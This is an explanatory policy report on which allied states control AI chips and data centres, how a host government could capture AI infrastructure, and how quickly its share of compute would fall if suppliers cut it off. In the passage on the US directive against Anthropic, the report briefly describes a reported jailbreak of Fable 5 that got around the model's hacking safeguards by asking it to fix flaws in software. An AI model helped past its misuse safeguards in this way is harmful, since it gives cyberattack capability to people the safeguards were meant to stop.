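# Spreading control of AI chips and data centres across allied states as a check on any one government

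## Which countries hold which parts of AI infrastructure?

Advanced AI systems run on tens of thousands of specialised chips working together in data centres that can draw as much electricity as a city. Most of that computing power is in the United States. Making the chips depends on factories and laboratories in the United States, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, and none of these countries could soon replace all the others. The appeal of spreading control this way is that if no country can build and run advanced AI alone, perhaps no single government can seize it.

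Spreading control is meant to prevent *capture*, in which one government, or a faction within it, takes control of AI infrastructure and uses it free of the usual legal and political limits. The government best placed to try this is the *host state*, the country where a data centre or factory stands. The *supplier states* are the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, the allied countries other than the United States that make essential parts of the chip supply chain. They might restrain a host state by withholding what they make, or by sharing control of the infrastructure it runs. Sharing control also creates a risk of *coordinated misuse*, an abuse that several of the sharing governments agree to or tolerate. A rule that stops one government from acting alone would not by itself prevent this.

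How much restraint suppliers could exert depends on *chokepoints*, which are stages of the supply chain that a few firms or one country control and that others cannot soon replace. It also depends on what "control" means when a firm has its head office in one country and its factory in another. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the chain into 137 elements and records, for each country, which elements its firms supply and which come from its territory. Swiss firms supply nine elements, while one element comes from Swiss territory. Vietnamese firms supply one, while plants in Vietnam supply four. Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection is enough to establish that the government controls anything.

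### One chip, from design to data centre

American companies design most AI chips. Nvidia, a Californian company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Google and Amazon, which design chips for their own data centres, supply much of the remainder. Engineers lay out the billions of transistors on such a chip with specialised software, most of which comes from Synopsys and Cadence, both in California, and Siemens EDA, an American-based business with a German parent.

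Next, a factory has to print the design onto silicon. The finest layers of an advanced chip require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier, according to *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority*, a study from the Washington think tank CSIS. Key parts of these machines come from other countries. A laser from the German firm Trumpf strikes droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, turning the tin into plasma that emits light at a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. Glass absorbs this light, so the machine steers it with mirrors, which only Zeiss, another German firm, can polish smoothly enough. The light source comes from Cymer in San Diego, which ASML owns, so part of the Dutch company's chokepoint is in the United States. For less demanding layers and older chips, factories use deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines,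 and there ASML competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan.

Lithography is one of hundreds of steps in making a chip. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, all based in California, make machines that deposit, etch and inspect a chip's layers. Tokyo Electron competes with them and dominates the market for machines that coat wafers with photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical in which the pattern forms. Japanese firms also sell most of the world's photoresist, and more blank silicon wafers than any other country's firms. Goods like these are easy to overlook. Liu and Turobov's project reviewed 117 policy documents and found no mention of a third of the 137 elements.

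*AI chip components documentation*, from the research group Epoch AI, tracks three main inputs to AI chips: logic wafers, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging. The logic wafers carry the processors that do the arithmetic, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI. High-bandwidth memory is ordinary memory stacked many layers high so that data can reach the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share* (2026) gives SK Hynix 50% of that market in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung 33% and the American firm Micron 18% (the shares are rounded). The two South Korean firms, SK Hynix and Samsung, together hold about 83%, up from 79% a year earlier, although SK Hynix's own share fell from 64%.

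Packaging joins the processor and the memory stacks side by side on a common base with very dense wiring, because ordinary circuit boards would be too slow. Plants in Taiwan package nearly all advanced AI chips, according to the Taiwanese news report *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* (何, 2026). A customer whose processors are made in an American factory therefore still depends on Taiwan unless someone can also package them elsewhere.

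The consultancy Accenture estimates, according to CSIS, that the inputs to a typical chip may cross borders 70 times or more before the chip reaches its buyer. The last crossing is usually into the United States.

### Where the chips are running

Counting the world's AI chips by country is harder than it sounds, and the shares in circulation measure several different things.

*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) puts the American share of global AI computing capacity at about 75%, China's at 15% and the European Union's at 5%. It is a memo by researchers, several of them at Oxford, who want middle-sized democracies to build advanced AI together. Its chart is dated October 2025, but the source is a partial count by Epoch AI of clusters of AI chips as of May 2025. The chart shows the United States, China and the rest of the G7 with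 a combined total of about 1.4 million "H100-equivalents", a unit that converts every chip into the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Stanford HAI's world total is 17.1 million. Capacity grew between the two counts, but not twelvefold, so the 75% is based on a sample.

In October 2026, Epoch AI used another method to estimate where advanced chips had gone, combining customs records with data on domestic production. Customs records catch most of the flow because nearly all advanced chips pass through Taiwan. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that an estimated 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself. All other countries, including the five supplier states, share the remaining 18% or so.

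The 75% and 72% figures come from different methods, so the drop between them is not evidence of American decline. In the customs data, the American share is rising. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays Epoch's yearly numbers, puts the American share of new computing power at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024 and about 72% in 2025. The share was 78% in the first half of 2026, as 何 also reports.

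The estimate for China is the uncertain one. A Federal Reserve note (2026), which used Epoch's older cluster data, treats the Chinese entries as lower bounds because so little about Chinese systems is public. Customs records also miss smuggled chips. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, about a third of all the computing power there, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. This uncertainty makes only a modest difference to the question of capture, because the American share would still be about 65% even if China had twice the computing power in the customs estimate.

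Ownership differs from location, although the figures are similar. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Some of their chips run abroad. When Microsoft operates a data centre in Sweden, Sweden is the host state and its police can enter the building, but the US government has authority over the parent company. The United States therefore has some control over a good deal of computing power abroad, in addition to what it hosts.

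The American share is much lower when measured by number of data centres. The United States has 5,427, or 45% of the world total, according to an Allianz Trade study summarised in Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. That figure is misleading because it combines AI sites with every other kind of data centre. The American share of the largest AI sites is closer to its share of chips. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that China had three of the top 60. The sixty-odd sites in that survey, some still under construction, correspond to roughly 27% of the AI compute now deployed worldwide.

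All these shares describe, with varying accuracy, *installed compute*, the chips already running in data centres. This is what a government would get if it seized its data centres. The supplier states control new supply, the chips and machines still to be delivered. If the Netherlands or South Korea refused an export licence, that would not stop a processor already running in Texas.

New chips quickly come to make up most of the installed computing power, however. Emberson calculates in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has multiplied by about 3.3 each year since 2022. According to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You), the computing power sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, multiplying by about 2.5 each year. If the stock multiplies by 3.3 in a year, the older chips make up 1/3.3 of it, or 30%, at the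 end of that year, and the new ones make up 70%. If it multiplies by 2.5, the new ones still make up 60%. Both shares of new chips would be higher if the calculation included the chips that owners retire. Cutting off a government's supply would therefore not reduce its computing power on the first day, but after a year it would have perhaps a third of what it could otherwise have expected.

### How the foreign direct product rule works

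The countries in the chip supply chain appear to depend on one another. The United States needs Dutch lithography machines, the Netherlands needs light sources made in California, and everyone needs Taiwan's chip factories. However, American law gives the United States more leverage than the others.

Export controls normally require anyone shipping listed goods out of a country to get a licence first. The *foreign direct product rule* extends American controls to goods that never enter the United States. In outline, it covers a foreign-made product that meets two tests. The product must be made directly from American technology or software, or with equipment that is itself the product of such technology, and it must be going to particular countries, buyers or uses. The foreign seller then needs a licence from the US Department of Commerce.

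The December 2024 version of the rule covered foreign-made chipmaking equipment "that contain[s] any amount of U.S.-origin integrated circuits". For example, a Malaysian firm would need Washington's permission to sell an etching machine of its own design to a Chinese chip factory on Washington's restricted list. The machine, like every modern machine, would contain a small controller chip. Even if a Taiwanese plant made that chip, the rule would count it as American if the plant used American tools. CSIS concludes that this definition in effect treats every chip on earth as American in origin. Washington exempted exports from some allied countries with their own controls, including Japan and the Netherlands, though the Dutch have had to deal with Washington knowing that it could apply the rule to them.

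CSIS compared the export laws of the European Union, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan and found no meaningful equivalent of the US foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to some goods made abroad with American technology. These governments can restrict what leaves their own territory. In 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for some chipmaking equipment that had not needed them, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment under a 1949 law. But they cannot control what other countries make with the equipment once it has been exported. Nearly all of Nvidia's leading processors are made in factories that use many machines from the Dutch company ASML, yet Dutch law has no provision for treating a processor made in Taiwan as a Dutch product and requiring Dutch permission to ship it to Virginia.

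This seems to be the main weakness in any argument that infers political restraint directly from market shares. ASML's 100% share means that no other company can make its machine, but who can forbid the machine's sale, and to whom, depends on law and on what each government fears from the others. In both respects, the country that hosts most of the data centres also has the most power over the others.

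### Accidental and deliberate checks

Nobody designed this division of the supply chain as a safeguard. ASML is the only maker of EUV lithography machines because it and its partners kept investing in the technology after Nikon and Canon gave up, and TSMC prospered by making other companies' chips better than they could. If the resulting dependence restrains a government, it is an *accidental check*. No treaty specifies which abuses would justify the Netherlands in stopping deliveries, or who would decide that one had occurred. The parts of the supply chain belong to companies with shareholders and American customers. A government could also end its dependence by paying for factories at home, which would break no promise.

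Under a *deliberate check*, the partners would agree to share control. They would settle in advance which actions need whose consent, and each would have a practical means of refusing. This could be a vote on a governing board, a share of the data centres on its own soil, part of a cryptographic key without which the system won't run, or an off-switch that lets a party outside the host state stop a data centre or its chips. Such an arrangement could reach installed compute, which the accidental check does not. But the government it was meant to restrain would have to consent to it, and it could give the same powers to partners who might one day agree to abuse them.

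Allied governments already coordinate on chips, but they do so to secure supplies and compete with China. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) describes Pax Silica, a State Department initiative that presents allied cooperation on semiconductors and critical minerals as a condition of competitiveness in AI. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) similarly argues that the United States cannot match China's scale without a coalition, and that allied firms need a market outside China large enough to justify their investment. Such a coalition could make its members even more dependent on one another without giving the Japanese or Dutch government any say over how an American government uses the chips it has already installed.

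## How could one government take control of AI infrastructure on its soil?

A government can control what a data centre does without owning it or sending anyone inside. It could order the firm that runs the systems to stop serving other customers, or compel the firm to work for the state. It could take over the firm's management or ownership. Or it could leave both unchanged and use the firm's systems in secret, under contracts that few people are allowed to read.

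Two disputes in the United States and one in the Netherlands show which of these powers already exist. The governments acted under existing statutes and mostly in public view, so none of the disputes amounted to capture. But a government attempting capture would probably begin with the same statutes.

### Ordering a firm to cut off other users

On 12 June 2026, the American AI company Anthropic received an export-control directive from the US government requiring it to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the directive covered foreigners inside and outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed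 the directive came from the Commerce Department.

Export controls can apply inside the country because American law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, called a "deemed export", even if the foreigner is in California. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the directive as the first known use of export controls on a particular frontier model (one of the most capable models of its time). The restriction could also cover indirect use, such as a bank's foreign employee using an internal tool built on Fable 5.

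Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, rather than sort its customers by nationality. Amazon, which offers the models through its cloud service, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions" (LBC, 2026). Amazon's regions include data centres in Europe and Asia, so hosting a data centre gave an allied government no say in whether the models ran there.

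Anthropic says the letter gave no specific reasons. The company understood that the government had learned of a way to "jailbreak" Fable 5, or get around its safeguards against misuse for hacking. As officials described it to Anthropic, the method was mainly to ask the model to read some software and fix the flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. This account comes from a company that had just lost the use of its best product, and it doesn't settle whether the government had good grounds.

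The Commerce Department later lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The suspension had lasted 19 days.

Allied governments could see this almost at once because their citizens lost access, but they had no obvious way to stop it. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, yet the directive covered British nationals like other foreigners. The more immediate pressure on Washington was probably domestic, since American customers had lost the models too. That pressure would be weaker if AI companies could check nationality reliably and cut off only foreigners.

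Denying service to others could help a government carry out a takeover, even though it gives the government no new capability. If the government kept the best models for itself, its opponents and allies would be left with weaker ones.

### Compelling a firm to work for the state

Anthropic had a $200 million contract with the Pentagon. The company ruled out using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the Pentagon's AI contracts permit "any lawful use" within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave the company until that Friday to agree. He warned that the government might otherwise invoke the Defense Production Act, according to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein,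 2026).

Amodei refused two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the department had also threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk", and pointed out that the threats contradicted each other. The label would treat the company as a danger to national security, while an order under the Act would treat its model as essential to national security.

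The Defense Production Act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. Its most familiar power, which agencies use regularly, lets the government require a firm to fill its orders for existing products before those of other customers. A broader provision lets the president require firms to accept contracts, and "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary. The government used this provision to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War and to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Rozenshtein nonetheless describes these broader powers as largely untested.

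On a plain reading, "facilities" would include data centres. A president could therefore try ordering a cloud company to give government work most of the time on its chips, while leaving the company's name, staff and shareholders unchanged.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's legal position depends on what it demands from Anthropic. If it wants the same model without the contractual limits, it can argue that it is only changing the terms of sale. Anthropic could answer that it has never sold Claude without limits, so this would be a new product, and regulations normally let companies refuse orders for things they don't supply. He considers the question open but thinks the Act's broad wording may favour the government.

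Forcing a company to retrain its model would be harder to defend. Rozenshtein compares it to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software that would unlock iPhones. In one case, a New York judge refused to order Apple to help. The government would have a stronger statute this time, but it would still be asking a company to build something it does not make. A retraining order might also violate the company's freedom of speech if courts regard training choices as expression.

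Contracts are only one kind of limit on how a government can use an AI model. Anthropic also trains Claude to refuse some tasks, so a government that had won better contract terms might find that the model still refused. In that case, it would need either the company's engineers or a copy of the *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone with a usable copy of the weights can run the model and, with enough skill, retrain it.

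A company that ignored an order under the Act would risk criminal penalties. Rozenshtein thinks a company would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary halt, which judges can sometimes grant within days. But he notes that the government may not need to win, because a credible threat might be enough to change a company's behaviour.

In the end, the government used procurement law. President Trump and Hegseth announced on 27 February that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain, and Hegseth issued a formal determination on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and told contractors not to use them in Pentagon work, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) said the determination did not affect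 the vast majority of Anthropic's customers.

The department had relied on two statutes, and the courts ruled differently on them. On 27 August a federal court in California set aside the designation under a law that defines a supply-chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an "adversary". On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the exclusion under the other law, which has a broader definition. The majority held that Anthropic had "manipulated" Claude, in the statute's sense, by training restrictions into it, even though the company had no bad motive. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes Hegseth's response: "Confirmed: @AnthropicAI = Supply Chain Risk". Anthropic said it was considering further review.

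National Law Review warns that the appeals court's reasoning could cover any supplier able to cut off a service for non-payment or change it through a software update. The same reasoning might also cover a foreign partner that held an off-switch for an American data centre.

Anthropic kept its two limits and lost the Pentagon's business, which is some evidence that a company can refuse. But Rozenshtein reports that other leading AI companies had already accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and that Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too. One company's refusal does little to restrain a government that can buy a similar model elsewhere.

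Foreign governments could follow all this through press statements and court rulings, but they had no part in it. They might not even learn of an order that a company obeyed quietly. The Act was due to expire in December 2026 (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*), though Congress has extended it many times before. Phillips also reports that Trump thinks the Act and existing national security laws give the government enough power to deal with threats from AI.

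#### Does the Super Intelligence Force add new powers?

Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October 2026, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows an executive order requiring agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) describes the group as a task force that will reach out to consumers, religious organisations and AI companies, among others.

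The announcement of Trump's "Super Intelligence Force" does not give it power to seize a data centre or issue orders to a company. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* found no indication of its authority or oversight duties, and no role for it in enforcing the voluntary safety accord that six technology companies had signed the week before. The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Part of its task is to consider how the government could respond better to AI incidents under its existing powers.

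The Force could still make those powers easier to use together. Besides Clayton, its leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and the Pentagon's chief technology official, and it reports directly to the president and his chief of staff. On 5 November the Justice Department announced its own task force to coordinate its AI cases and liaise with Clayton's group (National Law Review, *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, 2026). The department could already prosecute people before either group existed.

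### Taking over management or ownership

On 30 September 2025 the Dutch minister of economic affairs, Vincent Karremans, took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Netherlands-based chipmaker owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. Nexperia makes chips for cars and consumer electronics and has no significant role in AI, but the case shows how quickly a government can take charge of a technology company and how another government can respond.

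Karremans used the Goods Availability Act, an emergency law that no minister had invoked since 1952 (Evertiq, *Netherlands lifts control of Nexperia after talks with China*, 2025). The order let him block or reverse company decisions while production continued (Government of the Netherlands, *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act*, 2025). Nexperia could not move parts of its business, dismiss executives or make major strategic decisions without approval (Saha, *Dutch government lifts emergency controls on Nexperia*, 2025). The minister gained this control of management without having to buy or confiscate any shares.

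The Dutch government said it feared losing technology and production capacity that Europe might need in an emergency. It accused Nexperia's chief executive of trying to transfer assets and knowledge to a foreign entity. Daily Sabah's *Netherlands suspends control of Chinese-owned chipmaker Nexperia* notes that the Dutch acted after Washington had put Wingtech on its "entity list" of companies subject to export controls.

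China retaliated by stopping exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory. Daily Sabah dates the ban to 4 October, while the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) gives 14 October. The Dutch government announced its order on 12 October, so if the earlier date is correct, China responded before the order was public. Carmakers, which use large numbers of Nexperia's chips, feared serious disruption.

Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, 50 days after issuing it. The Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) presents the suspension as a constructive step after China had begun to restore supplies. Taylor Wessing suggests that pressure from the car industry may have contributed. China's ban probably helped bring about the suspension, but it is hard to say how much, because Beijing eased the ban as part of a wider trade truce with the United States. The Dutch government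 kept some oversight, as Nexperia still has to tell the minister about certain transfers, according to Loyens & Loeff's *Government intervention*.

China had leverage because a Dutch-run company needed a factory on Chinese soil, and because car factories use up chips every day. To respond in the same way to an American takeover, allies would need to withhold something that a running data centre needs just as urgently, which rules out new AI chips.

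The case is also a reason for caution about relying on supplier states as guardians. The Netherlands would share control of AI infrastructure under most versions of the idea, and it used an old law and one ministerial order to take control of a chip company. Karremans had reasons that many Europeans would accept, and his government later consulted its partners about suspending the order, but a future Dutch government might have worse reasons. Any plan to put data centres or keys in allied countries has to allow for one of those countries seizing its share.

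A US president would face a higher legal barrier to seizing AI infrastructure outright. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not take over the country's steel mills without authority from Congress. If Congress authorises the government to take private property, the Constitution requires fair compensation. These rules protect owners better than they protect the public from misuse of AI, because a president who can get enough computing power through contracts or the Defense Production Act may not need to own the company.

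An allied government would probably notice if Washington replaced the management of Amazon or Microsoft. It could then order local managers at the companies' data centres on its own soil to ignore the new directors, but it could not do this for data centres in Virginia.

### Using the systems in secret

A government that already buys AI services may not need to take over the infrastructure that runs them. According to Amodei, the Pentagon and other national security agencies were using Claude for intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations by February 2026. Some of this work ran on classified networks, where the government decides who may know about it. The legal basis is an ordinary contract and the laws that protect official secrets.

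Classified work is a normal part of national defence and doesn't by itself amount to capture, but its secrecy could let officials move from permitted uses of AI to abusive ones without any visible event. Some of the abusive uses might be legal at first. Amodei's example is that the US government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Analysts could never read them all, but an AI system could assemble them into a profile of almost anyone. A contract that allowed "any lawful use" would not prevent this, which is one reason Anthropic insisted on its own limit.

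If the officials went further and broke the law, they would have to worry about domestic checks from judges, congressional committees and colleagues who might talk to the press. An allied government would see very little, because the building, the electricity bills and the chip deliveries could look the same whether the computers were used to serve customers or to spy on them.

Secret use might also need only a small part of the available computing power. If the United States has about 72% of the 17.1 million H100-equivalents that Stanford HAI counted worldwide, 1% of the American total would be roughly 120,000. An ally with careful records of every chip it helped make could not tell that someone had diverted that many to another purpose.

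There is less direct evidence about secret use than about the other routes because governments do not disclose it. Allied intelligence services might hear of it through their own sources or from company employees. But they could not count on finding out early, and they might hesitate to accuse a close ally on the basis of a leak.

### What each route would need from abroad

A host state could begin any of these routes with the chips already in its data centres, without asking another government. Denying service is the easiest because it needs no computing power. The June directive took effect in data centres abroad as well as in the United States.

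A government that compels operators to serve it, takes over their management or secretly uses their data centres can rely on the computers already there. It would need new chips only to expand or to replace equipment that fails. How soon that would matter depends on how fast the stock grows and how long it lasts. A government that wanted to intimidate its opponents before an election might need the computers for only a few months.

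Foreign consent matters when a government takes over a company that has part of its operations in another country. The Dutch government could control decisions at Nexperia's headquarters in Nijmegen, but it could not make the company's Chinese factory ship its products. If the US government took over a chip designer such as Nvidia, it would need Taiwan's cooperation to keep producing chips. But if it took over a cloud company, the American data centres could keep running even if every foreign one stopped.

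## How long could a government manage without its allies' supplies?

If its allies stopped supplying it, the United States would need only electricity, cooling and occasional repairs to keep its data centres running. It would be unable to add chips and, more gradually, would lose the ability to replace those that fail.

The host would feel a cutoff sooner from some suppliers than from others. If Taiwan stopped shipping finished processors, or South Korea stopped shipping memory, deliveries would end once stocks and goods in transit ran out. If the Netherlands stopped shipping lithography machines, factories that already had them would keep producing, and the host would lose only the output of factories not yet equipped. Withdrawing the engineers who service the machines would take effect later than stopping chip shipments but sooner than stopping machine shipments.

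### How fast the host's share would fall

Suppose the world has 100 units of AI computing power and the host state has 75, roughly the American share in the partial dataset behind *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). Each year 10% of chips fail, but new production still triples the world's stock. If the suppliers send every new chip elsewhere, after a year the host still has 67.5 units and can do nine-tenths of what it could before. But the world now has 300 units, so the host's share has fallen to 22.5%.

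Call the host's starting share *s*, the fraction of chips that fail each year *f*, and the yearly growth factor of the world's stock *g*. The host's share after *t* years is then

*s* × ((1 − *f*) / *g*)^*t*

With the numbers above, that is 0.75 × 0.3^*t*, which drops below half after about four months.

The host keeps its share of chips if it can stop everyone else's supply too. The United States could withhold American chip designs and design software, and use the foreign direct product rule against factories that depend on American tools. If nobody gets new chips, every country loses 10% of its stock. The host then has 67.5 units out of 90, which is still 75%.

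Current figures change the first result very little. Epoch AI's customs estimate puts 72% of the computing power added since 2022 in the United States. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year, and an AFP article carried by SpaceDaily gives an annual failure rate of 9%. With these inputs, the host falls below half of the world's computing power after a little over four months. After a year it has 65.5 of the world's 260 units, or 25%. The host starts with a smaller share than in the example, but the rest of the world also catches up more slowly.

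The growth rate is uncertain. Epoch AI finds that the world's stock tripled in 2025, but that growth in new capacity has slowed sharply from about sixfold in 2023. Raw computing power may also understate what the host would miss, because newer chips are better suited to running AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves. Epoch's index of capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the same year. If the host had 72% of that capacity too, its share would fall to about 14% after a year without new chips.

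"Elsewhere" includes China, which has about 10% of the total. If China's share stayed the same, the remaining countries' combined share would overtake the host's after a little over five months. But American companies would own some of the data centres in those countries, and the directive against Anthropic's models showed that Washington can exercise authority over those.

The harder problem is that most of the diverted chips would be American designs. A government in the middle of a takeover would have little reason to let Nvidia keep supplying countries that had just cut off that government's own supplies. Allied factories could go on making chips from designs they already held, but they would be defying the designs' owners and American export law, and they would get no new designs. The host's share would therefore fall rapidly only if Washington did not retaliate or the allies could manage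 without American help.

China would be a small exception to a general freeze, because Huawei designs its own chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, so Chinese production alone would lower the host's share from 72% to perhaps 69% in a year.

### Failures, electricity and better software

The 9% failure rate probably comes from *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's account of training a large model. Over 54 days, a job on about 16,000 processors suffered 419 unexpected interruptions, 58.7% of them caused by processor problems. At that rate, roughly one processor in ten would cause an interruption each year. But an interruption doesn't necessarily mean a chip is dead, since many faulty machines work again after a restart or repair.

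More recent data suggest lower losses. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), a job on about 32,000 processors had 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers. Faults in the processors' memory and computing circuits caused about 30% of them. If each server held eight processors, as is usual, these faults would affect about 3% of processors a year, though again some would be repairable.

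Repairs might be the weak point in a cut-off. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites IBM's experience that 2% to 5% of hardware failed each month, with many of the failures requiring repair by the vendor. If every failure permanently disabled a machine, the host would lose between a fifth and almost half of its machines in a year. That estimate is too pessimistic for the United States, where many of the vendors are American and operators could take parts from broken servers. Even so, the failure rates suggest that stocks of spare memory and circuit boards would matter more than the lifespan of the processors.

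Evidence from Titan, an older supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, supports both high and low estimates of how quickly chips fail. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a failure rate of 0.3 a year because Titan's processors lasted about 2.8 years on average before failing. In *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, Goedecke found that over 95% of the Titan processors closest to the supply of cold air survived for three years. He chose those processors to separate the chips' own lifespan from the effects of poor cooling, so his figure is close to a best case. He also cites the head of Amazon's cloud business, who claimed in February 2026 that the business had never retired a server with Nvidia's A100, a chip that went on sale in 2020.

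Critics of the AI industry often say chips have a useful life of two or three years, while Nvidia says four to six. They disagree partly about when replacing a chip makes financial sense. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* explains that the owner of a data centre with a fixed electricity supply may replace a working chip because a newer one earns several times as much per kilowatt. A cut-off would remove that reason because there would be no newer chips to install.

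The failure rate makes little difference to the host's share in the first year. Even if 30% of its chips failed, its share would be 19% instead of 25%. But the rate matters much more for how long the host could manage without its allies' supplies. At 9% a year, its stock would take more than seven years to fall by half, while at 30% it would take just under two.

Electricity is a more serious obstacle for the allies. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports that the world's AI chips needed over 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice what New York City uses. At current growth rates, countries outside the United States would have to accommodate, within a year, new chips equal to about 1.7 times the world's existing stock. At the same efficiency, those chips would need about 17 gigawatts. Newer chips do more work per watt, which would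 lower the figure, but the stock has also grown since January, which would raise it. For comparison, *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025) describes a planned campus in Abu Dhabi that would draw 5 gigawatts.

If the other countries could power only the chips they had expected to receive anyway, and the rest sat in warehouses, the host would take almost eleven months to fall below half of the world's running capacity and would still have 47% after a year. Storing the extra chips would keep them from the host, but it would not give the allies more computing capacity to offset the host's. Someone else would also have to pay for those chips, because the big American cloud companies could no longer buy them.

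Some chips would probably also get through to the host, as they have to China despite years of American enforcement. If a tenth of the world's new chips reached the host, it would have 32% of the total after a year.

The table shows these results, all for a world that starts with 100 units. Except for the round-number example, each row uses the current figures with one assumption changed.

| Assumption | Host's units after a year | Host's share after a year | Months until its share falls below half |
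|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Round-number example | 67.5 | 22.5% | 4.0 |
| Current figures | 65.5 | 25% | 4.2 |
| World stock grows 3.3-fold | 65.5 | 20% | 3.4 |
| 30% of chips fail each year | 50.4 | 19% | 3.3 |
| A tenth of new chips reach the host | 82.4 | 32% | 5.0 |
| Others can power only the chips they expected | 65.5 | 47% | 10.8 |
| Nobody gets new chips | 65.5 | 72% | Never |

None of these figures includes the effect of better software. Egan reports that improved algorithms halve the computing power needed to train a model of a given capability about every eight months. If that continued and the host could use the improvements, after a year its remaining 65.5 units would do the work of about 185 of today's units. With uninterrupted supplies and no better algorithms, it would have had 187. Better software could therefore make up for almost all the deliveries missed in the first year.

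The estimate is for training models, and the efficiency of running them may not improve at the same pace. Finding better algorithms also takes computing power for experiments, so a host with a shrinking stock of chips might fall behind, though it could still copy published methods. Analysts at Alpine Macro, quoted in Fortune (2025), point out that software developed for new processors can also speed up older chips such as Nvidia's five-year-old A100.

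Other countries would have the same software, so the host's share of computing power would not recover. But that share matters mainly in a contest between countries. The amount of computing power a government would need to monitor its own citizens does not depend on how much other countries have.

### How soon factories would miss ASML

A chip factory needs more continuous support from its suppliers than a data centre does. Its lithography machines need adjustment, spare parts and people who know how to fit them. Dylan, in *Challenges to Chokepoints*, notes that ASML stations engineers alongside its machines. He gives the example of replacing the wiring around the nozzle in an EUV light source, a job that nobody has automated and that engineers learn by doing. Evertiq's *ASML*, a trade-press report, says EUV machines would stop working without their technicians.

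The only published estimate of timing concerns China. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) says, without giving a source, that Chinese factories would face falling yields (the proportion of chips that work) within 12 to 18 months if they lost ASML's maintenance. The article is about an American bill that would ban both sales and servicing for certain Chinese factories. The machines at issue are DUV models. EUV machines are more complex, so they might deteriorate sooner. CNAS's *MATCHing Policy to Strategy* (2026), from a Washington think tank that supports the bill, is less specific, reporting experts' view that China would struggle to keep its lithography equipment running.

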